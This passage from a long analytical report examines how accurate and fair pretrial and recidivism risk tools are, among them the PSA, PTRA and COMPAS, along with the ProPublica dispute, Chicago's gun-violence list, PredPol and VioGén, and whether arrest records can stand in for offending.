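The AUC can be calculated from the same table by pairing each person who had a new arrest with each person who did not. The person with the arrest has the higher score in 59.6% of pairs, an equal score in 16.6%, and the lower score in 23.8%. Counting ties as half gives an AUC of 0.679, compared with the published 0.678. A tool with an AUC in the high 0.60s can therefore rank nearly a quarter of these pairs in the wrong order.

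The missed-court score did better, with an AUC of 0.713. Of the people who scored 1, 10.0% missed court, compared with 51.5% of those who scored 6. The violence flag did worse, with an AUC of 0.584. Of the 1,388 people with a flag, 12.7% had a new violent arrest or charge, compared with 4.7% of everyone else, so about seven in eight flagged people had none. The flag still has the strongest association of the three in the study's regression, but that comparison is unfair because it sets the whole difference between flag and no flag against a single step on a six-step scale.

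Severson and colleagues say they kept only people released before trial, but their table of case characteristics lists just 83.4% of the sample as released. If the others stayed in jail, they had little chance to miss court or commit a crime outside, so the real failure rates among released people were higher than those above.

### Results from other studies

In the main systematic review of earlier work, *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (2021), Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues covered 11 studies of six tools that had appeared by December 2018 and judged accuracy to be typically good to excellent. For the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), Severson and colleagues cite a 2018 Kentucky study with AUCs from 0.67 to 0.70 and a 2021 study of 10,289 felony cases in Bernalillo County, New Mexico. The New Mexico study found AUCs of 0.64 for both missed court and new arrest, and 0.57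 for the violence flag. In a 2024 update with 22,387 cases from the same county, *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*, Severson and Ferguson found AUCs between 0.58 and 0.69.

Federal courts use a different tool, the Pretrial Risk Assessment (PTRA). Officers score defendants on 11 items, including criminal history, employment, education, housing and drug problems, and the total places each defendant in one of five categories. In the 2018 study by Cohen and colleagues, 2.6% of people in the lowest category had a new arrest before their case closed, compared with 16.5% in the highest. In *Revising the Pretrial Risk Assessment (PTRA)*, published in September 2024, Valdez Hoffer and Lowenkamp repeated the analysis on 114,827 people released between fiscal years 2016 and 2022.

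| Study | Tool and place | People or cases | AUC, missed court | AUC, new arrest | AUC, new violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severson and colleagues | PSA, two New Mexico districts | 10,872 | 0.713 | 0.678 | 0.584 |
| Lovins and Magnuson | PSA, Multnomah County | 7,077 | 0.633 | 0.658 | 0.524 |
| Valdez Hoffer and Lowenkamp | PTRA, federal courts | 114,827 | 0.706 | 0.675 | 0.680 |

The adjectives these studies use to describe accuracy are less comparable than the numbers. Valdez Hoffer and Lowenkamp place all their AUCs, including 0.675, in the "good to excellent" or "moderate to large" range, while Severson and colleagues call 0.678 "fair". Multnomah's AUC of 0.63 for missed court appearances is acceptable on the Oregon study's scale but poor on the New Mexico study's. No such scale reflects what a court does to people with high scores.

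Violent arrest is the outcome judges probably worry about most, and the PSA's violence flag performed worst in both local studies. In Multnomah, 485 people had a flag, and about 49 of them had a new violent arrest. About 382 other violent arrests involved people without a flag. For a yes-or-no flag, the AUC is the average of the share of people with violent arrests who had a flag (11%) and the share of people without violent arrests who had no flag (93%). That average is 0.52, hardly better than guessing. The county had expected the flag to perform poorly and had decided not to show it to judges.

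Both teams attribute the flag's weak performance at least partly to the rarity of violence. But violent arrests are even rarer among federal defendants (1.5%, against roughly 6% in the two local samples), and the federal tool still reached an AUC of 0.680. Severson and colleagues also mention that a flag has only two values, which seems the better explanation. The PSA reduces a total of zero to seven points to yes or no, so someone with no points gets the same result as someone with three. A county could easily test this by calculating the AUC of the point total. The federal defendants and tool also differ from the local ones in other ways, so the comparison only suggests the cause.

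Critics and defenders of the tools can both find support in these numbers. The Pretrial Justice Institute, which used to promote pretrial tools, called in 2020 for their abolition and described their results as "very weak guesses about the future". *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, 2021) responded that the tools should be compared with a judge who has a few minutes and a pile of documents, and that statistical predictions generally beat unaided judgement. An AUC of 0.68 is weak grounds for jailing someone but may still be better than a hurried guess. The accuracy studies above cannot settle this dispute because they did not record what judges would have predicted.

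### Results by race and sex

Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues note in their systematic review that people often confuse several questions about bias. Black defendants may receive higher scores on average and may have more recorded offences, but predictive validity concerns the narrower question of whether the scores overstate or understate a group's risk compared with what then happens. In Multnomah, 22% of Black defendants got the lowest new-arrest score, compared with 30% of white and 44% of Hispanic defendants. Those figures alone do not show an error, but they do show who will bear the consequences of the tool.

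AUCs are fairly close across racial groups. In Multnomah, the AUCs for new arrests were 0.646 for white, 0.627 for Black and 0.677 for Hispanic defendants, and for missed court appearances they were 0.630, 0.607 and 0.635, respectively. The systematic review also found broadly similar accuracy across racial groups, except in three comparisons, where the tools were notably less accurate for defendants of colour. *Revalidation of the Federal PTRA*, a study of the same 85,369 defendants, reports AUCs for the federal tool between 0.65 and 0.73 across groups by race, ethnicity and sex.

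Two groups can have similar AUCs even when the same score corresponds to different outcome rates in each group. Lovins and Magnuson found AUCs for missed court of 0.639 for men and 0.619 for women, and concluded that the tool works similarly for both. But in their data, women missed court more often than men at all six score levels. Among people with a missed-court score of 1, 12.7% of men and 21.3% of women missed court. The rates were 33.0% and 43.1% at a score of 4, and 40.0% and 56.0% at a score of 6, though only 50 women had a 6. Separate AUCs for men and women can't detect this difference because each one compares people only with others of the same sex.

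A better test fits a regression that predicts the outcome from the score, the person's group and the interaction between the two. If group still helps predict the outcome after accounting for the score, the same score means a different risk for different groups. RTI's *Validation and Predictive Bias Testing of the Public Safety Assessment* (2023) used regressions to test for race and sex bias in 20,209 cases from Fulton County, Georgia. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research reports that the regressions showed no evidence of either.

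NAPSA's *Pretrial Assessments* (2024), a list from the national association of pretrial agencies, records no bias for the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Houston or in Pierce County, Washington, but records bias by race and sex in San Francisco. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which has its own tool, the score for predicting missed court dates was miscalibrated by race and sex until researchers revised the model.

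Results for the violence flag conflict across jurisdictions. In Bernalillo County it performed poorly for Black defendants. In Multnomah its AUC was higher for Black defendants (0.546) than for white (0.507) or Hispanic defendants (0.513), but all three figures are close to chance. The 2025 New Mexico study could not compare accuracy by race because 64.6% of the records lacked that information and only 78 people were recorded as Black.

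### Why these tools usually pass

Pretrial tools have an easier task than the police lists because they predict missed court dates and new arrests, which are common in local courts. The New Mexico sample contains more than 2,000 people with new arrests, enough to estimate the rate at each score to within a few percentage points. Flags are also right more often when the outcome is common. In New Mexico, about two in five people who scored 6 had a new arrest, though that is only about twice the rate expected by chance. The invented city's list did ten times better than chance but was right only one time in 20. The forecast period is also short, since the average release in New Mexico lasted under four months.

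The inputs are also stable. Age and past convictions are recorded in court databases, and two clerks who look them up should get the same answer. This was not true of "quality police contacts" in Los Angeles. Multnomah County switched to the PSA in June 2023 because its previous tool required a jail interview and staff could not interview everyone. Several inputs record earlier instances of the outcome, and someone who has missed court twice in two years is fairly likely to miss it again.

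A fixed, published formula also makes a risk tool easier to validate. The weights in the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) came from old cases in other places, so a local study cannot overstate the tool's accuracy by testing it on the same data used to set its weights. Researchers in Oregon and New Mexico could also test the same nine factors years apart, whereas the Chicago police kept changing their model.

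A drawback of a fixed formula is that it keeps inputs that do not work locally. In Bernalillo County, Severson and Ferguson found that the age factors had virtually no correlation with new arrests or violent arrests. In the two other New Mexico districts, age at arrest was the strongest predictor of new arrests in the machine-learning models that Severson and colleagues fitted. In those models, missed court dates from more than two years ago were the best predictor of missing court, and recent ones were among the weakest. The PSA instead gives up to four points for recent misses and one for old ones. When inputs overlap, such rankings can divide the credit between them almost arbitrarily, so these results are a reason to re-examine the weights but not yet to change them.

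Passing an accuracy study is also little evidence that staff enter the facts correctly. Bechtel and colleagues knew of no attempt to check whether pretrial staff score the tools accurately and consistently. Automatic calculation prevents arithmetic errors, but the Dutch case shows that a program can get the formula wrong for years. A study that recalculates scores from raw records would miss such a fault, and one that uses the scores on file, as Lovins and Magnuson's did, would find worse accuracy without revealing the cause.

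### Why a tool needs checking again in each place

The missed-court score ranked defendants almost equally well in the two New Mexico districts, with an AUC of 0.704 in the First District and 0.700 in the Thirteenth. But 35.0% of defendants missed court in the First District and 21.1% in the Thirteenth, so a judge who moved between them would need to attach different odds to the same score.

The combined AUC of 0.713 is higher than the AUC for either district alone. Defendants in the First District have higher scores and miss more court dates on average, so part of the combined AUC comes from distinguishing between the districts, which doesn't help a judge who sits in only one of them. On the study's own scale, the tool is "good" for the two districts together and "fair" for each one separately.

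Comparisons between states are less exact. Among people with a missed-court score of 6, 51.5% missed court in New Mexico and 43.2% did in Multnomah. In Multnomah, people who scored 5 missed court slightly more often than people who scored 6. The PSA ranked people reasonably well in the New Mexico sample, which contained only felony cases, but its AUC among felony defendants in Multnomah fell to 0.587 for missed court and 0.592 for new arrest. Lovins and Magnuson suggest that felony cases last longer and that courts vary in how much absence they tolerate, but they could not test either explanation.

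Places also count outcomes differently. The PSA's definition of a new arrest includes a citation or a summons. Multnomah counted only bookings into jail, New Mexico counted any new arrest or charge, and the federal study of 2018 counted only arrests by state and local police. A missed court date counts under the PSA's definition only if the court responds with a warrant or something similar. Multnomah's definition of violence came from a local working group and includes first-degree burglary and hazing. So a difference in AUC between two counties may come from differences in their defendants, their courts or how they count outcomes.

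Few of these studies are fully independent audits. The federal studies come from the office that built the PTRA and oversees the officers who use it. The University of New Mexico worked for the courts office that was expanding the PSA across the state. PRA's study of Pennington County received money from the MacArthur Foundation, and Desmarais, the first author of the systematic review, was working at PRA by 2021. Arnold Ventures, which developed the PSA, supports APPR, the body that publishes many of the local studies. Lovins and Magnuson, of the research organisation JSP, name no funder. Despite these ties, some of the studies report poor results for the violence flag, but both of the newest local studies recommend that the courts keep the tool.

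California has gone furthest in requiring local checks. The first deadline was July 2021, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release* page. The county studies test different outcomes. Sacramento County's *Sacramento SB 36 County PSA Validation* (2022) looked at new arrests, new charges and new convictions separately, which shows whether the result depends on police decisions alone. The *Yolo Final Report* (2021) found an AUC of 0.67 for the Ohio pretrial tool, but the outcome was whether officials revoked release, which they may do for a broken condition as well as a crime.

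Some counties have found it hard to check a tool's accuracy locally. Sutter County's *Pretrial Risk Assessment compliance with SB 36 & AB 3364* page points to data from Calaveras and Tuolumne counties, which it describes as similar. A county would have to show that similarity, given how much the rate of missed court dates differs between two districts of New Mexico. Other counties changed tools. The Judicial Council of California's *SB 36 Pretrial Aggregated Data Report* (2024) lists Nevada and Sierra counties under both the Ohio tool and the PSA, and a court can't use evidence about one tool to judge the other.

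Even a careful local study may not test the recommendation the judge sees. San Francisco has its own rules for turning a PSA score into a recommendation, and the *SF PSA Validation* (2021) explains that for certain charges these rules override the score, raising the supervision level or advising against release. The study tested how accurately the score predicts, so it does not show whether the overrides identify people at higher risk.

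## Re-analysis by outsiders: COMPAS and other disputed scores

Most accuracy studies of pretrial tools came from researchers with ties to the courts or to the tools' backers. The best-known audit of a risk score came from journalists, who worked without the developer's cooperation. In 2016 ProPublica, an American nonprofit newsroom, tested COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), made by Northpointe, now called equivant. COMPAS scores people from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing a new crime, with separate scores for violent crime and for missing court. Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

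### Matching scores to arrests in Broward County

According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people who were scored at the pretrial stage. They then downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong.

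The reporters defined a new crime as an offence that led to a jail booking within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing court. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high, and they counted both medium and high as predictions that the person would reoffend. The table gives their results for Black and white defendants. The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest whom the software had rated low.

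| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of new arrest | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| False positive rate | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| False negative rate | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Positive predictive value | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have had a medium or high score. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), the article that made these results famous, concluded that the software was biased against Black people. It opened with an 18-year-old Black woman who scored 8 after taking a child's bicycle and had no new charges two years later, and a 41-year-old white man with armed robbery convictions who scored 3 and later broke into a warehouse. The pair proves little, because any tool with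 an AUC near 0.7 will rank many pairs in the wrong order.

The reporters also ran a regression controlling for age, sex, criminal record and later arrests, and found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score.

### The replies

In a 37-page critique, Northpointe argued mainly that a medium or high score was right about equally often for both races, as the last row of the table shows. The company called the unequal error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups with different scores, a passage ProPublica quoted in its response.

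Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp reached the same conclusion from ProPublica's own data in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They had no stake in COMPAS, though Lowenkamp worked for the federal courts office that runs its own risk tools. Among 5,278 Black and white defendants, a given score corresponded to nearly the same rate of new arrests whatever the person's race. Of those with low scores, 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants were arrested again. The rates were 53% and 56% for medium scores, and 73% and 75% for high scores. The AUC was 0.69 for white and 0.70 for Black defendants. Once their regression included the score, race had no statistically significant effect on the prediction.

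Critics of ProPublica's analysis also objected that Northpointe had built the general score for people on probation or parole, not for people awaiting trial. The warning is fair, but it applies more to Broward County, which used the score before trial, than to the reporters, who tested it as the county used it. They also faulted ProPublica for grouping medium scores with high ones. When Flores and colleagues counted only high scores as a flag, the false positive rates fell to 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, but the ratio between the rates grew, as ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* points out.

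The reporters' regression finding is weaker. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to work out how COMPAS uses age. The company's documentation describes the score as a weighted sum in which each extra year of age lowers the risk by the same amount. People with no record before their current arrest should have the lowest possible score for their age, so the bottom edge of a plot of scores against age should be a straight line. In the Broward data the edge is curved, falling by about 0.056 points a year up to age 33 but by only 0.021 a year after 50. When Rudin and colleagues subtracted this curve, they found that COMPAS did not necessarily depend on race.

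The published version of ProPublica's COMPAS regression sorts people into three age bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. Critics have described it as assuming a straight line for age, which is inaccurate, but a similar objection applies because the regression treats a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old as the same age. If Black defendants in the middle band were younger on average, some of the effect of age would show up as an effect of race.

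The clearest miscalibration in the data involved sex, but it got much less attention. ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of women with a high score reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. Flores and colleagues likewise found in a regression that women's odds of a new arrest were about 40% lower than men's at the same score, age and race. By the standard that the defenders of COMPAS proposed, the score overstated women's risk. Northpointe sold a version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

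### Why both sets of numbers are right

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that the two sides were describing consequences of the same arithmetic. Here p is the base rate, PPV the positive predictive value, FPR the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate. In a group of N people, pN are arrested again, and the score flags a share 1 − FNR of them, which gives pN × (1 − FNR) correct flags.

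For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. With a PPV of 60%, for example, there are two wrong flags for every three correct ones. Multiplying gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people with no new arrest gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula holds for any yes-or-no flag that correctly identifies at least one person, however the flag was produced. Suppose a score has a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 35% in each of two groups of 1,000 people with different base rates.

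| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People with a new arrest | 500 | 300 |
| Correct flags (65% of them) | 325 | 195 |
| Wrong flags (two for every three correct) | 217 | 130 |
| People with no new arrest | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 19% |

Flags are equally reliable in both groups, and the score misses the same share of future arrests in each. But among people with no new arrest, those in the first group are more than twice as likely to be flagged. Northpointe could not have fixed this by reprogramming COMPAS, because when base rates differ, an imperfect score whose flags are equally reliable in both groups must have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates, or both.

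With Broward's base rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, and the same PPV and FNR as in the example, the false positive rates would be about 46% and 28%. The actual rate for white defendants was 23%, mainly because COMPAS missed a much larger share of the white defendants who had a new arrest. The formula makes some gap unavoidable, but the size of the gap in Broward also depended on where the cutoff fell in each group's range of scores.

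### What the formula leaves to judgement

The formula does not determine which rates a county should equalise. Chouldechova lists the options, and each has a drawback. A developer could keep the PPV equal and bring the Black false positive rate down to the white one, but then the score would miss about 70% of the Black defendants who go on to have a new arrest. The developer could also equalise both error rates and let the PPV differ, for instance by using a separate cutoff for each race. With separate cutoffs, the same score would lead to different treatment depending on race, which many people would call unfair on its face.

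The best option depends largely on what happens to people who are flagged. If high scores bring stricter penalties, a higher false positive rate means that more people in that group are penalised for crimes they were not going to commit. If a high score brings a place in a job programme, the same gap means that one group gets more help. Chouldechova found that the gap in false positive rates remained among defendants with few or no past offences, and also after adjusting for age, sex, past offences and the seriousness of the charge.

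Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that equal false positive rates are not a measure of fairness, so failing to achieve them is no loss. One reason to doubt the measure is that a group's rate depends on who else is in the group. If Broward County had arrested 1,000 more white people for trivial offences, and all of them had scored low and had no new arrest, the white false positive rate would have fallen from 23% to 14%. The racial gap would have widened, although every other defendant's score and treatment would have been the same. Rudin and colleagues add that a score based only on a defendant's age would be as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure.

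Equal PPV is not a sufficient test either. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's. A judge wants to know how likely someone with a given score is to reoffend, while a defendant who will not reoffend wants to know the chance of getting a high score anyway. All of these rates are based on arrests, which may not track crimes equally well in both groups.

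ProPublica was right about who bore the errors but wrong to treat the unequal errors as proof that the formula itself was biased. Northpointe was right about what a score meant, but this does not show that a county should use the score to keep people in jail.

### The error that both sides missed

In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) identified a mistake in the Broward data that researchers had overlooked through three years of argument. He found it by plotting the dates when defendants were scored. ProPublica's arrest records ended on April 1, 2016, so nobody scored after April 1, 2014 could have a full two years of follow-up. The reporters correctly dropped people scored after the 2014 date who had no new arrest, but kept the 998 who had one.

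The two-year sample therefore contained 44% more people with a new arrest than it should have. Barenstein removed the 998 and recalculated.

| | ProPublica's sample | Corrected sample |
|---|---|---|
| People | 7,214 | 6,216 |
| Base rate | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| PPV, all defendants | 61% | 52% |
| PPV, Black defendants | 63% | 55% |
| PPV, white defendants | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate, Black defendants | 44.8% | 44.8% |
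| False positive rate, white defendants | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate, Black defendants | 28.0% | 27.9% |
| False negative rate, white defendants | 47.7% | 48.8% |

The false positive rates did not change because they are calculated only from people with no new arrest, whom the mistake did not affect. The false negative rates barely changed because the 998 extra people had much the same mix of scores as the other people with new arrests. ProPublica's central finding about race therefore still held after the mistake was corrected.

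The error had a larger effect on the figures that COMPAS's defenders relied on. After the correction, a medium or high score was right only about half the time, and the difference in PPV between Black and white defendants grew from about four percentage points to about six. Northpointe's critique and the paper by Flores and colleagues both used the faulty sample, and neither identified the error. On one measure, though, the correction favored COMPAS. A flagged person was 1.45 times as likely as the average defendant to have a new arrest, up from 1.36 times in the faulty sample.

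Barenstein could find the mistake because ProPublica had published its data and code. The sample had become one of the most widely used in research on algorithmic fairness, and most of the researchers who worked with it used it as published.

### Lay people and a model with two inputs

*The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) also used the Broward data to challenge COMPAS, but by testing whether it predicted better than ordinary people. Dressel and Farid recruited 400 people online. Each read 50 short descriptions of real defendants that gave their sex, age, current charge and past adult and juvenile offences, and guessed whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. They were right 62% of the time on average, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

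Dressel and Farid also built a simple model that was nearly as accurate as COMPAS. Its two inputs were age and number of past convictions, according to Dartmouth's 2018 press release, *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers*.

In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant replied that COMPAS uses six inputs to predict risk, not the 137 the study mentioned. The other questions measure people's needs, such as treatment or training. The company also suspected that the researchers had tested the two-input model on the same data they used to fit it, which would overstate its accuracy. This is probably a minor worry, because a model with so few inputs has little room to overfit thousands of cases. Using only six inputs makes the result less surprising, but it hardly helps the company, since a county could get nearly the same predictions from two facts already in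 its files.

Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, objected that the experiment had made the task too easy for people. The descriptions contained only facts known to predict reoffending, whereas a judge has to pick those facts out of irrelevant and prejudicial material. Participants also learned after each guess whether they were right, feedback that judges rarely get. Holsinger and colleagues added that COMPAS had still outperformed the participants by a small but statistically significant margin. Their suggestion that participants might have looked up the best predictors of crime online to earn a $5 bonus is speculation.

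*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) tested the main objections with 645 new participants. Under conditions like the original ones, the results were nearly the same, with 64% accuracy for people and 65% for COMPAS. When the question was changed to whether Broward defendants would have a new arrest for a violent crime, which only 11% did, COMPAS was right 89% of the time. Participants were right 83% of the time if they learned the answer after each guess and 60% if they did not. They kept overestimating the risk even though the researchers had repeatedly told them how rare the outcome was.

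Lin and colleagues note that predicting "no violent arrest" for everybody would also have been about 89% accurate, so the comparison is better evidence of people's mistakes than of the software's skill. A fairer test is whether a ranking puts the right people near the top. Using data from a southwestern state on who returned to prison, the researchers gave participants ten extra facts about each person, on matters such as work and drug use. The half that participants rated riskiest included 58% of those who returned, little better than the 50% expected by chance, while the half that the state's own risk tool rated riskiest included 74%.

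These experiments suggest that COMPAS predicts only slightly better than untrained people who are given just the few facts that matter, and that statistical tools do clearly better than untrained people who must pick out those facts themselves. None of the participants was a judge deciding a real case, so the comparison that courts most need is still missing. The objection that a much simpler formula would do about as well still stands. Rudin and colleagues also raise it and add that a judge could memorise such a formula.

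Overall accuracy was a poor measure of COMPAS in this dispute. In Barenstein's corrected sample, COMPAS classified 65.8% of defendants correctly, while predicting no new arrest for anyone would have been correct for 63.8%.

### Working backwards from Chicago's scores

In 2017 Chicago published a version of its Strategic Subject List online, with scores but without names, and kept the algorithm secret. The New York Times' *Inside the Algorithm That Tries to Predict Gun Violence in Chicago* (2017) describes how reporters fitted a regression that predicted each person's score from the other facts in the file. The predictions were very accurate, which suggests that the reporters had most of the algorithm's inputs.

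Age had the largest effect on a person's score, which ranged from 0 to 500. The score fell by about 40 points for each decade of age, and nobody over 30 was in the highest category, which began at 480. Being the victim of a shooting or an assault raised the score much more than arrests for weapons or drugs did. Gang membership made almost no difference.

The New York Times went too far in presenting some of these results as facts about who gets involved in shootings. The regression recovered the weight the algorithm gave each input. The reporters would have gotten the same result even if the algorithm gave gang membership too little weight. To learn whether gang members were at higher risk, they would have had to predict shootings rather than scores.

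The released file could be used to test the police's public claims. In 2016 the police superintendent said that about 1,400 people were responsible for much of the city's violence, and another report cited the department as saying that 1,500 people on the list were behind most of the gun violence. The reporters found that the 1,400 people with the highest scores accounted for less than 20% of the violence.

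That is still a remarkable concentration for 1,400 people in a city of 2.7 million, but it is far from a majority. Even this figure probably overstates how well the list predicted violence. The algorithm raised people's scores after they were involved in violence, by about 20 points for someone shot a few months earlier, so some of the 1,400 will have reached the top because of the shootings that the reporters were counting. For the same reason, it is hard to interpret the finding that more than a third of the people with a score of 500 were involved in a shooting or murder in 2016. A clean test would need scores recorded before the shootings.

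The police had also said in 2016 that more than 70% of the people shot in the city so far that year were on the list. The list had nearly 400,000 names, or about 15% of the population, so this was much less impressive than it sounded next to the talk of 1,400 people. Being on the list meant little more than having been arrested recently in Chicago. People on it were about five times as likely to be shot as the city's average resident, which a department could have learned from its arrest records without an algorithm. The 70% is a measure of recall, which is easy to raise by making a list longer.

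Reporters could not fully establish how the scores worked. View from the Ground's *Chicago's Criminal Justice Playbook*, a newsletter, summarises an interview in which the algorithm's designer reportedly described a second step that adjusted scores for a person's associates, including people arrested alongside them. This was meant to explain how a young man with no arrests for violence or guns could have the maximum score. The inspector general's later account of version 5 lists eight inputs, which do not include the records of associates, so the two accounts cannot both be complete. A young man who had been shot more than once might also have got a very high score without that step. When the Chicago Sun-Times and independent journalists sued for the algorithm, a deputy chief said the department had withheld it partly because gangs could use it to work out which of their rivals were at risk.

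### Checks in Plainfield and Spain

Outsiders can test place-based predictions more easily than scores for people, because checking whether a crime happened at a given place and time requires no private records about anyone. In October 2023 the technology newsroom The Markup checked 23,631 forecasts made for Plainfield, New Jersey, between February and December 2018 by the PredPol software, whose maker had since renamed itself Geolitica. Fewer than 100 of the forecasts, under half a percent, matched a crime of the predicted type later reported to the police. The rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1% for burglaries.

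A police captain told the reporters that the department had hardly used the software, which weakens the usual defence of failed crime forecasts, that patrols went to the spot and prevented the crime. The success rate alone does not show that the forecasts were no better than chance. Each one covered a small area for a single shift, and crimes are rare on that scale, so random guesses might have done much worse. An auditor would have to compare the forecasts with random locations, or with a map of last year's crimes, to find out. For an officer deciding whether to drive to a predicted spot, the low rate matters more than that comparison, because fewer than one trip in 230 would have coincided with the crime. The company was already preparing to close at the end of that year.

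An adversarial audit is one done without the cooperation of the system's owner. Auditors who cannot get any scores have to use other evidence. VioGén, the Spanish interior ministry's system, estimates the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner will suffer it again, and the police use the result to decide how much protection she gets. Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, published an audit of VioGén in 2022 without access to the ministry's data. It interviewed women who had gone through the system and combined their accounts with public documents and statistics. One of its main concerns was that officers could raise the automatic score but kept it in about 95% of cases.

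Interviews of this kind can reveal things that no accuracy study would, such as whether women understood the questions or answered them while still in shock. They cannot show how well the score predicts. Public records of killings offer some evidence of that, but they are easy to misread. A Spanish judicial review of 98 killings of women found that VioGén had rated 55 of the victims at negligible or low risk. The system failed those 55 women, but the figure reveals little about how well it ranked women by risk unless we know how many had each rating. Suppose nine in ten women in the system had one of the two lowest ratings. The other tenth would then account for 44% of the killings, and women in that tenth would be about seven times as likely to be killed as the rest. Police protection may also have prevented some killings among women with high ratings. The ministry introduced a revised version,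 VioGén 2, in 2025, and dropped the lowest rating.

### Where secrecy stops an outside audit

These cases differ mainly in what data the auditors could obtain. ProPublica had names, dates of birth and scores, and could use public records to find out what had happened to each person. With these data, it was possible to calculate every disputed measure of accuracy, and outsiders could find the reporters' mistake. The Chicago file had no names, so nobody could match it with court or hospital records, and reporters relied on the department's own account of who had been involved in violence.

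Outside researchers could not use the Broward data to check whether COMPAS had calculated anyone's score correctly. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* article reports that Northpointe disclosed the basics of its formula shortly before publication but kept the calculations secret as proprietary. Rudin and colleagues could reconstruct all four inputs to the part of the score that covers past crime, but they had none of the 12 questions on education and work and none of the 10 on drug use. They found defendants with long criminal histories and low scores, but could not tell whether the cause was typing errors, faulty software or a formula that gives past crimes less weight than people assume.

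Nobody outside equivant can check COMPAS against its formula, whereas anyone could have done so with OxRec. The jail in Bernalillo County, New Mexico, still uses COMPAS to judge which inmates are likely to cause trouble. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a University of New Mexico study from 2026, tests the tool there over four years. Two equivant researchers did the jail's previous validation, in 2020.

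## What arrest and court records can and cannot show about a prediction

The accuracy studies of pretrial tools and COMPAS compared scores with arrests or missed court dates in official records. Those records have two problems that a larger sample cannot fix. An arrest or missed court date is only a proxy, so it may not match the behaviour that worries a judge. The records also contain no outcomes for people who stayed in jail, whom judges had usually detained because they seemed risky.

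### From an offence to an arrest

For an offence to lead to an arrest, somebody has to report it or an officer has to see it, and the police then have to identify a suspect and find them. A score fitted to arrests predicts the outcome of this whole process, so it partly predicts what the police will do.

Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, calculated the share of violent crimes reported to the police that led to an arrest. They used about 3.5 million incidents from 2007 to 2016 that police in 16 US states had sent to an FBI database. Each involved one victim and one offender, and the police had recorded both as Black or white. The calculation was possible because the database describes offenders even when the police never caught them.

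| Offence | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders | Average gap within a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% | 2 points |
| Rape | 27% | 25% | 2 points |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% | 11 points |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% | 6 points |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% | 6 points |

White offenders were more likely than Black offenders to be arrested for every type of violence, which is the opposite of what many critics of risk scores expect. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 white defendants and 200 of 1,000 Black defendants each commit one robbery that the victim reports. At the rates in the table, police would arrest 72 of the white robbers and 38 of the Black ones. A score that matched the arrest records perfectly would give white defendants an average risk of 7.2% and Black defendants 3.8%, although both groups had offended equally often.

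In Tennessee, the arrest rate for simple assault was 20 percentage points higher for white offenders than for Black offenders, and much of that gap comes from where people live. Memphis police made an arrest in 26% of cases and Nashville-area police in 54%, but within each place the rates for Black and white offenders were similar. Memphis accounted for 51% of the state's incidents with a Black offender and 5% of those with a white offender. A county that builds a score from its own records would avoid most of this distortion. A score built on cases from many places might not, because people from a city where the police solve few assaults would look safer than they are.

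Some criminologists consider arrests a nearly unbiased measure of racial differences in violent offending. Fogliato and colleagues summarize the evidence for this view. In surveys of victims, the racial mix of violent offenders roughly matches the mix among people arrested. Earlier studies of reported crimes also found that Black offenders were less likely to be arrested than white ones, and police have less discretion over violent crimes than over drug offenses. This evidence makes it unlikely that biased arrests explain most of the racial difference in arrests for violence, but it doesn't show that arrests accurately measure how often a given person offends. Only about a quarter of reported rapes led to an arrest, so a score fitted to arrests would put the risk of another rape at about a quarter of its true level, even before counting unreported rapes.

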